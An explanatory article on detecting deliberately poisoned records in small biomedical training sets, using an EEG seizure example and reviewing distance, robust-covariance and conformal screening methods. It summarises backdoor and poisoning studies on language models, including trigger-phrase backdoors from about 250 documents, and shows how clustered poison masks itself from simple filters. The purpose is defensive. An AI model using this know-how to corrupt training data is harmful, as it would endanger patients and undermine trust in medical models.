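# Screening small biomedical datasets for poisoned records before training

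## How training data is poisoned and how a filter screens it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data, by adding records or altering existing ones, to change what the finished model does. Data sanitisation tries to catch this before the final model is trained, by scoring every record for suspicion and removing or correcting the most suspicious. Researchers developed most of the methods on spam, network traffic, photographs and text, with thousands or millions of examples, whereas a medical study may have a few hundred recordings from a few dozen people.

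A record is one training example, and in biomedicine it consists of measurements, a label, and the patient they came from. For example, a hospital might have a dataset of 200 EEG recordings (traces of the brain's electrical activity, recorded by scalp electrodes), ten from each of 20 patients. A neurologist has labelled each recording by whether it contains seizure activity, and the hospital wants a model that can label recordings from new patients in the same way.

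It matters which patient each recording came from. Ten recordings of one person look alike because they share a skull, a drug regimen and often a set of electrodes, so 200 recordings from 20 people carry much less information than 200 recordings from 200 people would. Anyone who controls what one of those 20 patients contributes also controls ten records, or 5% of the dataset.

### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can change

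The crudest attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning because it makes the model unusable. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer only on a chosen case, such as a particular patient's next recording being labeled seizure-free. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

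Ordinary testing usually exposes an availability attack, as NIST points out, because accuracy drops. It is a poor guide to the other two, which may barely change accuracy. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* compares versions of the language model GPT-4o that were trained further on clean or poisoned medical examples and then tested on general medical questions. On one question set, the version with poisoned vaccine advice scored 78.87%, against 81.93% for its clean counterpart. The version with poisoned advice on diagnostic tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. The largest drops included one of 6.5 points on another question set, for the version with poisoned drug advice, but a small study could miss even that. If the hospital holds back four of its 20 patients for testing, it has 40 test recordings, and each mistake lowers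 accuracy by 2.5 points.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker alters. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label, for example by marking a seizure recording "no seizure". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly alters the measurements and leaves a label that still looks correct. One version, feature collision, exploits the way a model represents each record as a list of numbers, in what is called its feature space. The attacker adjusts a training record until its representation is almost the same as the target's. If a recording correctly labelled "no seizure" now sits next to the target patient's recording in that space, a model that learns the first label will tend to give the second recording the same one. Attackers can also change measurements and labels together, or invent whole records, and most backdoors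 work this way. In BadNets, which NIST dates to 2017 and credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as the class they wanted. A study of EEG classifiers used a small pulse in the signal instead of a patch.

Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned records, according to NIST, but they don't require the attacker to control the labels. That suits a hospital, where the technician who makes a recording is often not the neurologist who labels it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates attackers who know the whole system from those who must train a stand-in model on similar data, craft the poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the real model. The stand-in is easier to train when a study uses a public archive, since anyone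 can download the same recordings.

A poisoned record is one that someone inserted or altered on purpose to change what the model learns. Every other record is honest, even if it is noisy, rare or mislabelled. A seizure recording marked as clear is poisoned if the annotator mislabelled it to spoil the model but honest if the annotator was just tired, and the two files may be identical. Accidental errors occur wherever annotators get tired or electrodes come loose, whereas an attacker can choose the records that change the model most. An attacker who knows which filter the hospital uses can also shape the records to pass it, which makes the poisoning an adaptive attack. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, warn that current quality checks in health care catch mislabelling and technical failures,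 not deliberate manipulation.

### What a filter does

Most filters follow the same procedure, whatever the mathematics inside:

1. Estimate what is normal. The filter might reduce each EEG recording to its signal strength in several frequency bands, then take the average of those numbers for all recordings with the same label.
2. Score each record. The score might be the distance between a recording and the average for its label. This is the suspicion score, and a higher one means the record is more likely to go.
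3. Remove every record above a cut-off, or send it to a person for review. A cut-off that catches the top 5% would take ten of the 200 recordings.
4. Fit the final model on the rest, here 190 recordings.

The filter first has to estimate what normal records look like from data that may already contain poisoned ones. Suppose 100 recordings are labelled "no seizure" and ten of them are poisoned, all shifted by the same amount in the same direction. Those ten move the average a tenth of the way towards themselves and widen the spread that the filter treats as normal. This effect is called masking when it shifts the filter's estimate so far that the poisoned records no longer stand out.

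Some filters train provisional models to score records, so "before training" here means before the final model is trained. NIST describes an early example, RONI, in which Nelson and colleagues excluded a record if adding it to the training set lowered the model's accuracy. Cretu and colleagues instead trained several models on different parts of the data and combined their votes to identify abnormal records. The hospital discards these provisional models after the third step and uses only the model from the fourth step for patients.

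Screening assumes that a record must be unusual to do harm. NIST makes the weaker claim that poisoned samples are "typically different" from samples that no adversary controls. The assumption is reasonable because a record that closely resembles clean records with the same label mostly teaches the model what it would have learned anyway, so an attacker who wants to change the model has to supply something different. NIST likewise describes a trade-off between how well an attack works and how easily a defender can detect it.

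Poisoned records don't always look unusual, however. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built poisoned data to get past filters of this kind. NIST also cites a result from Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without some extra assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Many unusual records are also harmless. If one of the 20 patients has a rare form of epilepsy, that patient's ten recordings will look strange, but they are real and may be the most valuable in the set.

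### Why the datasets are small and who can reach them

Each biomedical record needs a consenting patient, equipment, staff time and usually a specialist to label it. Rare conditions limit the numbers further, and privacy law makes it harder for hospitals to pool their data. These constraints keep datasets small and also expose them to records from outsiders. Cinà and colleagues note that, in machine learning generally, organisations that cannot afford to gather and label their own data take it from outside sources they have no way to trust.

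Public archives are the obvious route for poisoned records to enter a training set. Zhao and colleagues list open datasets, material scraped from the web and commercial data suppliers as sources through which poison can enter unnoticed. With the 200 recordings, this could happen if a team supplemented recordings of its own patients with others from an archive that accepts uploads.

A contributing site can poison a larger share of the data in a small study than in a large one. Abtahi and colleagues imagine one of 50 institutions contributing 250 poisoned samples, or 0.025% of the pooled data. In the EEG example, a clinic that recruited four of the 20 patients supplies 40 recordings, a fifth of the total. An annotator can poison the data without access to the measurements, and a study's only annotator can flip any label.

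Abtahi and colleagues treat routine insider access as the main threat. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who keep the electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators could all poison data without breaking into a system. Outsiders might have to break in, and Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on health care AI, point to known weaknesses in hospital image archives and to machines that still run Windows XP.

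Chang and colleagues also consider who might have a motive to poison medical data. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive, though they usually lack access to the data and would need a partner. Clinicians might profit from unnecessary treatment. Patients could tamper with data they supply from home, to hide a stigmatised condition or to move up a surgical waiting list. Technical papers rarely discuss patients as attackers, yet a study of this size could plausibly use home recordings.

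### How real the threat is

Searches of the web, the news and PubMed in December 2026 turned up no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a biomedical training set.

NIST lists three real cases from elsewhere: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Cinà and colleagues describe another, in which extremists uploaded mislabelled pictures of wheeled ovens to plant an antisemitic result in Google's image search. According to NIST, the attackers in its three cases relied on models that kept updating on new data after release. A hospital model that retrains every few months on new records gives attackers the same opening, but a research dataset that closes before training starts does not.

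In an experiment, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training text, which made harmful answers more likely. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says the clinical stakes "are not theoretical", but the example it gives is this experiment. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health research agency, describes the same work as a simulation.

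Abtahi and colleagues make the most thorough case that poisoning is a concern for health care, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR). They used 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight attack scenarios. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to the archive a hospital uses to retrain its pneumonia detector. In another, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories, which an AI note-taker copies into the health record. They estimate that this second attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

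Abtahi and colleagues say repeatedly that these scenarios are threat models, and they report no observed attack. They reserve a "high" confidence rating for scenarios with direct support from studies relevant to health care, and none of the eight receives it. Five are rated "medium" and three, including the scripted patients, are rated "low". Their estimate that an attack would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer is also expert judgement. In *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview with his university, Karolinska Institutet, Abtahi answered no when asked whether this is already happening in health care.

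It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of documented cases is. A few could have gone unnoticed, because a working backdoor would look like ordinary model error and regulators rarely require anyone to test for one. The sensible reading is that the attack is feasible but its frequency is unknown, which justifies cheap checks more readily than expensive ones.

### Do 100 to 500 poisoned samples suffice?

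According to the JMIR analysis, 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of 60% or more, whatever the size of the training set. Abtahi was more cautious when speaking to Karolinska Institutet, saying this was possible "in some settings". The evidence supports neither the conclusion that a dataset of 200 recordings is safe because someone would notice 100 bad ones, nor the conclusion that it is bound to be compromised because small datasets are easier to poison.

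Abtahi and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) to support their claim that an attack's success does not depend on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

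Adding clean data does not dilute the effect of a fixed number of poisoned records, which matters to anyone who trains on the whole web. But this finding does not establish how many poisoned records it would take to affect a different kind of model trained on a much smaller dataset. A dataset of 200 records cannot contain 250 poisoned ones, and 100 would be half the set, or ten patients' worth. The smallest dataset in Abtahi and colleagues' table of evidence has 1,000 samples, and the medical image collections they call small and specialised contain 10,000 to 50,000 images.

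The number of poisoned samples may not be the right thing to count. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on how many successive training steps include poison, each step being one small adjustment of the model. Abtahi and colleagues similarly argue that 250 samples, shown to the model in three to five passes through the data, make 750 to 1,250 exposures. A team with as little data as the EEG set might well make 100 passes, so ten poisoned recordings would produce 1,000 exposures, which is in the same range. It is therefore not safe to assume that an attack needs at least 100 poisoned samples, although ten may still be too few, because a model that sees the same ten recordings a hundred times may memorise them without learning the trigger as a general rule. A team with 200 recordings may also fit a simple classifier to a handful of features instead of using a neural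 network. In that case, a few extreme records can shift the boundary between the labels, and counting exposures makes little sense.

Other experiments confirm that an attack's success depends heavily on the set-up. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) kept the poison at 0.1% of the data and changed only the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Attack success fell from over 80% with one example per step to under 5% with 32. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found that no backdoor took hold in their fine-tuning test with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success also varied by task in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). It was almost complete on film reviews with 1% or 2% of the data poisoned, but only about 60% on hate speech with 10%. Accuracy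 on clean text stayed near 90% throughout.

So a team with 200 recordings would have to measure the dose on its own data and model, by planting poisoned recordings and observing the effect. Published work offers a starting range at best. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most research on backdoors assumes that the attacker controls at most 5% of the data. In the EEG set, that is at most ten recordings, which a single patient could supply.

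Small datasets are easier to defend in one respect, because a person can check every record. Zhao and colleagues observe that this is impractical with the volume of data used in deep learning. A neurologist can look through 200 EEG recordings in a few days. This review would expose a crude forgery or a flipped label on an obvious seizure, but probably not a clean-label change too faint to see.

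## Distance and density filters when records are few

The simplest filters flag records based only on their position in feature space. They need no provisional model or knowledge of the attack, but they do need a reasonably accurate estimate of how clean records are distributed. The accuracy of that estimate depends as much on the number of features as on the number of records.

For each of the 100 EEG recordings labelled "no seizure", the team could average the signal strength in each of five frequency bands across the scalp, giving five features, or keep the bands separate at each of 19 electrodes, giving 95. In the formulas below, n is the number of records with one label, p is the number of features, x is a record's list of p numbers, and m is the average list for its label. We assume the team has first rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of one.

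### How each score works

The most direct score is the distance to the class centre, ‖x − m‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between a record and the average for its label. It catches records that are moderately odd on many features but tends to miss those that are very odd on one. If the 95 features were independent and bell-shaped, the squared distances of unpoisoned recordings would average about 95, with a standard deviation of about 14. Moving one feature out to three standard deviations adds only about 8 to a recording's total, which is well within the normal variation. With five features, the total averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 3, so the same change stands out.

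For flipped labels, it makes more sense to measure distance along the line between the two class centres. The score is |(x − m)·u|, where u is the unit vector from one centre to the other. A seizure recording with a flipped label lies near the other class's centre and scores high, while oddities unrelated to the labels don't affect the score. But the team has to estimate the line from the data. Suppose ten patients supply the recordings with one label, ten others supply the rest, and each patient's recordings are nearly identical. With 95 features, chance differences between patients would put the centres about 4.4 standard deviations apart even if the labels meant nothing. Unless the real difference is larger than that, the estimated line points in a mostly random direction.

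Both scores assume that clean records with the same label cluster around one centre. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖, does not need that assumption and measures only how close a record is to its neighbours. In the EEG data, the result depends on k. Each patient has ten recordings, so with k = 5 every recording has five close neighbours from the same patient, and ten poisoned recordings from one patient all look normal. With k = 10, the tenth neighbour must come from another patient, so the distance flags the poisoned recordings, but it also flags clean recordings from a patient with a rare epilepsy.

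Principal component analysis can also flag records that break the usual pattern. It finds the directions along which the records vary most. The score for a record x is the residual ‖(x − m) − VVᵀ(x − m)‖, where m is the mean record and the columns of V are the main directions. This residual measures the part of the record that those directions cannot reproduce. With few records, one extreme record can pull a main direction towards itself and so have a small residual. Keeping too many directions is just as bad, because n records vary in at most n − 1 directions, and keeping all of those makes every residual zero.

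The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how features vary together. Its square is (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), where S is the covariance matrix, a table of each feature's variance and of how each pair of features moves together. Signals from neighbouring electrodes usually rise and fall together, so a recording with one high and the other low gets a large distance even if neither value is unusual on its own. The drawback is the number of quantities to estimate, since S has 15 distinct entries for five features and 4,560 for 95.

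An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the records at a random value, and repeats until every record is alone. The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts a record needs and c is the number expected for a dataset of that size, about 8.4 for 100 records. A recording that needs an average of three cuts scores 0.78, and a typical one scores 0.5. The method normally grows each tree from a random sample of 256 records, partly to break up groups of anomalies. With only 100 recordings, every tree uses all of them unless the team chooses a smaller sample. A typical recording needs about eight cuts, which can involve at most eight of the 95 features, so most trees will miss a change confined to one electrode.

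Ding, Yang and Huang (2021), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, screen for poisoned records with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method. A record is core if more than a set number of records lie within a radius r of it, border if it has fewer but lies within r of a core record, and an outlier otherwise. Linked core and border records form clusters, and Ding, Yang and Huang keep only the largest cluster for each label.

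Their proof that this removes all the poison assumes that honest records with the same label fill one connected region without gaps. The number of records needed for this grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the records vary. If the honest region is four times as wide as the gap between it and the poison, one term in the required number is 16 for two dimensions and 1,024 for five, before any constants. Ding and colleagues think the bound is probably too conservative because it is based on removing every poisoned record.

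### What the number of records rules out

Some failures follow from arithmetic alone, because no record in a set of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean on a single feature. Suppose one record lies a distance d above the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so those of the other n − 1 records add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and is then d²/(n − 1). The squared deviations of all n records therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1), or d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, so the standard deviation is at least d√n/(n − 1), which means d is at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations.

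Among ten records, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, and among 11 the limit is 3.02. A rule that flags records more than three standard deviations away therefore cannot flag any in a set of ten or fewer. If the hospital compared each patient's ten recordings only with one another, it would flag none of them, even if one file contained nothing but noise.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same limit. It equals the largest number of standard deviations by which any weighted sum of a record's features differs from that sum's mean. The one-feature limit applies to every such sum, so the squared distance cannot exceed (n − 1)²/n. *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* likewise treats its bounds as extensions of those for the most deviant value on one feature.

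Ignoring this ceiling leads to cut-offs that no record can reach. *Appropriate critical values when testing for a single multivariate outlier* (1996) uses clinical laboratory data from ten patients with five variables, where no squared distance can exceed 8.1. At the 5% level, the formula others had recommended gives a cut-off of about 45 for data of that size, while the paper's corrected formula gives about 7.2.

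With n − 1 features, every record has the maximum squared distance, (n − 1)²/n, so the score cannot rank them. For any chosen record, the other n − 1 records lie on a common flat surface, just as two points in a plane lie on a line and three points in space lie on a plane. Along the direction perpendicular to that surface, those records all have the same value and only the chosen record differs, which is the case where the one-feature limit becomes an equality. With n or more features, S has no ordinary inverse, but using the pseudoinverse gives the same result.

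Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove this for any dataset without redundant records, such as exact copies. They also show that the distance between any two records becomes constant, so a nearest-neighbour score based on Mahalanobis distances fails as well. Outliers become hard to detect even with fewer features, because the average squared distance is always p(n − 1)/n. For the 100 EEG recordings, no squared distance can exceed about 98. With five features the average is about 5, so an outlier can score far above it, but with 95 features the average is already 94.

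Choosing a two-dimensional projection of the data carefully doesn't help either. Pires and Branco prove that when a dataset of n points has at least n − 1 features, every two-dimensional arrangement of the points appears in some projection. A plot that shows one recording far from the others is therefore no evidence of an outlier, because every such dataset has a plot like that.

Ordinary distances still differ between records in this situation, but only because they take each feature's scale as given. The team has to assume that a change of one standard deviation matters equally at every electrode, and cannot confirm this from the data. Cutting 95 features to five before scoring avoids the arithmetic problem, but the filter then cannot detect poison in the discarded features.

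### How poisoned records hide one another

The one-feature limit is the mildest form of masking, in which a single record inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Several poisoned records inflate it much more effectively. Suppose the signal strength in one band is 8 for two of 20 clean recordings, 9 for five, 10 for six, 11 for five and 12 for two. An attacker then adds recordings with a strength of 20.

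| Poisoned recordings added | Mean | Standard deviation | Poisoned recordings' distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Median-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 6.7 |

A three-standard-deviation rule catches one poisoned recording but misses two, although neither has moved. With five, the poisoned recordings look unremarkable.

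Moving poisoned records further from the rest doesn't necessarily expose them. If identical poisoned records make up a share q of the total, they can never lie more than √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the mean, which is 3 when q is a tenth. Ten identical poisoned recordings among the 100 labelled "no seizure" would pass a rule that removes only records more than three standard deviations from the mean, however far away they were. More records would not help if the poisoned share stayed the same. An attacker who adapts to the rule can cluster the poisoned records on purpose.

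### Scores that resist masking

The last column of the table uses the median instead of the mean, and 1.48 times the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. The factor of 1.48 makes the two measures of spread agree for bell-shaped data. Extreme values barely affect either median until they approach half the records, so the poisoned recordings keep a score of 6.7. The score can flag recordings even when there are ten records or fewer, although its estimate of spread is then rough. When applied to each feature separately, it misses recordings whose values are unusual only in combination, such as a high value at one electrode and a low value at the next.

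The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) extends the idea to combinations of features. It looks for the h most tightly packed records, at least half of the total, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It then uses their mean and covariance to calculate a Mahalanobis distance for every record. Trying every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm starts from small random subsets. From each one, it calculates every record's distance, keeps the h nearest records, updates the mean and covariance, and repeats until the determinant stops falling.

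Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, demonstrate the effect on 59 Italian wines with 13 measured constituents. Seven wines stand out clearly by the robust distance, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flags none. None of these outliers was planted. The method needs more than twice as many records as variables, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five times as many, which their example falls slightly short of. They also warn that the usual cut-off often flags too many records.

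Setting h at half the records protects against the most poison but wastes clean data. With ten features, the variance estimates are about as noisy as ordinary estimates from a fifth of the records, according to Hubert and colleagues. A second pass that readmits records within the cut-off raises that fraction from a fifth to 82%, though both figures come from large-sample theory. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) notes that analysts often choose h conservatively, to keep out every possible outlier. In the EEG data, recordings from the same patient are tightly packed, so the most compact half could come from a handful of similar patients, and everyone else's recordings would then look suspicious.

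When features outnumber records, the MCD has no solution. Other robust covariance estimates that, like the MCD, stay consistent when features are rescaled or linearly combined would not help. *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification of high dimensional data* (2019) cites a proof that, with n records and n − 1 or more features, all such estimates are proportional to the ordinary covariance estimate. They therefore cannot rank the records either.

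*The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by giving up that consistency. It replaces the subset's covariance matrix S with ρT + (1 − ρ)cS, where T is a fixed target matrix, c is a correction factor and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. The simplest target treats the features as uncorrelated, after rescaling each by a robust measure of its spread. The method chooses the smallest ρ that keeps the matrix safely invertible, so it doesn't mix in T if there are enough records.

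This regularised form has no minimum sample size, but it doesn't add information about correlations beyond what the records contain. As the target gets more weight, the score gets closer to an ordinary distance on separately scaled features. *Median Radial Function* (2026) proposes a score that avoids covariance altogether, but also acknowledges that being able to calculate it with more features than records guarantees neither robustness nor better discrimination.

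Robust principal component analysis keeps extreme records from determining the main directions. One version, PcaGrid, searches for directions in which a robust measure of spread is largest. Another, called ROBPCA or PcaHubert, first reduces the number of dimensions and then applies the MCD. Both measure each record's distance from the centre within the main directions and its residual outside them. A poisoned recording might exaggerate a normal pattern and have a large distance, or break the pattern and have a large residual. Because PcaHubert applies the MCD after reduction, a sensible guide is five records for each direction kept.

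Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe a filter that finds the direction in which the records vary most. If the variance in that direction is larger than clean data should produce, the filter removes the records furthest out along it and starts again. A group of poisoned records inflates the variance in the direction of its shift, so the filter looks for the same inflated variance that causes masking. A straightforward version removed nothing in many realistic trials, so they tuned the threshold until the filter discarded roughly the expected share of poisoned records, which the user has to guess.

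The guarantees for this filter require far more data than those for the other filters. The table covers the case where a tenth of the records are poisoned. Its last two rows leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Records needed for each label | With 5 features | With 95 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | p + 2, for scores to differ at all | 7 | 97 |
| MCD, bare minimum | more than 2p | 11 | 191 |
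| MCD, recommended | more than 5p | 26 | 476 |
| Regularised MCD | no formal minimum | – | – |
| Variance filter, to estimate the mean | about p/0.1² | 500 | 9,500 |
| Variance filter, to estimate the covariance | about p²/0.1² | 2,500 | 900,000 |

With 100 recordings per label, the hospital could use the MCD on five features but not on 95. Its effective sample is smaller than 100, because these formulas assume independent records and each patient contributed ten.

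### Tests with known outliers

Robust filters can still raise many false alarms. Pires and Branco ran five outlier detectors designed for high-dimensional data on 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 gene measurements each. Each detector flagged between 7 and 28 samples, but all five flagged only two of the same samples. No outliers had been planted, so there was no way to tell which detectors were right. Pires and Branco then simulated 500 clean datasets with the same group sizes, averages and covariances. In the group of 40 samples, each detector should have flagged about one. The median number flagged was 12 for ROBPCA, 17 for the worst detector and two for each of the two best. With five genes instead of 2,000, four of the five detectors came closer to the intended rate.

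A more encouraging result comes from even smaller datasets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust principal component analysis for accurate outlier sample detection in RNA-Seq data*, tested PcaGrid and PcaHubert on RNA-seq, which measures gene activity by counting RNA fragments. They simulated two groups of three samples and added one simulated outlier at a time, 24 in all. Half the outliers imitated a patient with the wrong diagnosis, and half imitated one with unusually severe disease or an unusual response to a drug. The distance scores from ordinary principal component analysis did not flag the outliers, because each outlier had pulled the first component towards itself. PcaGrid caught all 24 with no false alarms. PcaHubert also caught all 24 but wrongly flagged a normal sample every time.

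Chen and colleagues report 100% sensitivity and specificity for PcaGrid, but this result depends on how they normalised the data. With the alternative normalisation, PcaGrid flagged clean samples in 4 of 24 runs with groups of six and in 8 of 24 with groups of 12. They also never planted more than one outlier at once, so the simulations provide little evidence about several poisoned records masking one another.

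They then tested both methods on real data from 12 mice, six of them lacking a gene called *SnoN*. When they added either a human brain sample or a mouse sample from a different part of the nervous system, both methods detected it. Such samples are much easier to detect than a subtle forgery. With no sample added, both methods flagged the same two mice. One mouse's sample had been accidentally corrupted by sitting in a freezer chamber for an hour before sectioning. Nobody could explain the other, but the team removed it anyway.

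Removing the two samples raised the number of genes that appeared to differ between the groups from at most 14 to 1,392. A separate laboratory test of 102 genes in other animals supported at least some of this gain. The analysis now found 51.9% of the differences confirmed by that test, up from at most 22.2%. But two other analyses of the cleaned data, which adjusted for RNA quality, found ten genes or fewer. The benefit of removing outliers therefore depended on the analysis that followed, and the mouse whose outlying result was unexplained may have been an unusual healthy animal.

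Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, already reduced to 20 dimensions. Plotted along their two main directions, the data resemble a map of Europe. The team added simulated noise designed to escape any check of individual points, and the map became unrecognisable. Their filter mostly restored it, whereas simply pruning distant points failed. Such noise is harder to filter out than accidental error, but it was not an attack on a medical classifier.

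The filter also removed real people's records, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four records in the dataset, and Diakonikolas and colleagues call it reasonable for any robust method to treat them as outliers. That may be acceptable for drawing a map, but in a medical dataset the same behaviour would remove patients from small groups, and the final model would be least reliable for those groups.

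Only the DBSCAN study tested deliberate poisoning, and it used no biomedical data. Ding and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. One attack flipped the most damaging labels and the other inserted specially constructed records. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 112 features, they poisoned 4% to 10% of the data and measured each filter by its F1 score, which combines the share of removed records that were poisoned with the share of poisoned records removed. A perfect score is 1.

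| Filter | F1 against label flipping | F1 against inserted records |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN, largest cluster kept | 0.72–0.86 | 0.72–0.87 |
| Distance to class centre | 0.34–0.40 | 0.65–0.69 |
| Distance along the line between centres | below 0.1 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | below 0.1 | at most 0.17 |

Ding and colleagues widened DBSCAN's radius until the number of records outside the largest cluster matched the number of poisoned records. This gave DBSCAN an important advantage, because a hospital would not know that number. Even if it did, EEG recordings from 20 patients may form 20 separate clusters. The radius would then have to grow until most of those clusters merged, and by then a poisoned patient's recordings might have merged with them.

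## Setting the cut-off and counting the honest patients removed

A filter's cut-off determines how many honest recordings the team loses along with the poisoned ones. Suppose six of the hospital's 200 EEG recordings are poisoned, and the filter has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of poisoned recordings) and a specificity of 90% (it keeps 90% of honest ones). On average, it flags 4.8 of the six poisoned recordings and 19.4 of the 194 honest ones. About five of the roughly 24 flagged recordings are therefore poisoned, a precision of about 20%.

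Precision is low because honest recordings outnumber poisoned ones by 32 to one. Even a sensitivity of 100% would raise precision only to 24%. Specificity matters much more, but it would have to reach 97.5% for half the flagged recordings to be poisoned.

The team could instead remove the top 5%, which always means ten recordings. The table compares the two rules, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread.

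| Poisoned recordings among the 200 | Fixed cut-off removes | "Top 5%" removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 honest | 10 honest |
| 6 | 5 poisoned, 19 honest | 4 poisoned, 6 honest |
| 20 | 16 poisoned, 18 honest | 8 poisoned, 2 honest |

The top 5% rule removes fewer honest recordings than the fixed cut-off when there is little poison, but it leaves at least ten poisoned recordings in place when there are 20. It also removes ten recordings from a clean dataset. The fixed cut-off removes about 20 from a clean dataset. That count typically varies by about four by chance, even if all the recordings are independent, so a count of 24 is no evidence that anything is wrong.

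Most datasets are probably clean, which increases the share of flagged recordings that are false alarms. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, the fixed cut-off would flag about 2,000 recordings across 100 datasets like this one, and about five would be poisoned.

### Turning scores into p-values

A more principled cut-off starts from the scores of recordings known to be honest. If n honest reference recordings are available, the conformal p-value of a new recording is

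p = (1 + number of reference recordings that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the new recording is honest and comes from the same source as the reference recordings, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The recording therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or less. This holds for any of the distance and density scores, whatever their distribution, provided the team fits the filter on other recordings.

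With n verified reference recordings, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), even for a recording of pure noise. Suppose the hospital verifies 80 recordings and tests the other 120. The smallest possible p-value is 1/81, or 1.2%. Even if the hospital flags only recordings that score above all 80 reference recordings, it should expect 1.5 false alarms among 120 honest recordings.

The chance of even one false alarm is called the family-wise error rate. The usual way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. With 120 recordings, each is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. A p-value that small is possible only if n + 1 is at least 2,400, so the hospital would need about 2,400 verified recordings to screen 120.

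False discovery control gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the average share of flagged recordings that are honest, so it allows some false alarms if there are enough real detections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k recordings, where α is the permitted share. If nothing is poisoned, every flag is false, and with α set to 10% the procedure has at most a 10% chance of flagging anything, whereas the top 5% rule still flags 5% of the recordings.

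The minimum p-value, 1/(n + 1) for n reference records, still limits detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) point out in *Beyond Validity* that the procedure can flag k of m tested records only if this minimum is at most αk/m. In their example, with 1,000 reference records, 1,000 tested records and α at 10%, k must be at least ten. The procedure is certain to find ten anomalies that all score above every reference record. If there are only five, it finds 3% of them on average, and improving the score cannot help.

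For the hospital, with 80 reference recordings and 120 to test, k must be at least 15, so six poisoned recordings alone are too few to detect, however extreme they are. Detecting them would take 199 reference recordings with α at 10%, or 399 with α at 5%. Both numbers are far below 2,400 but more than the hospital has.

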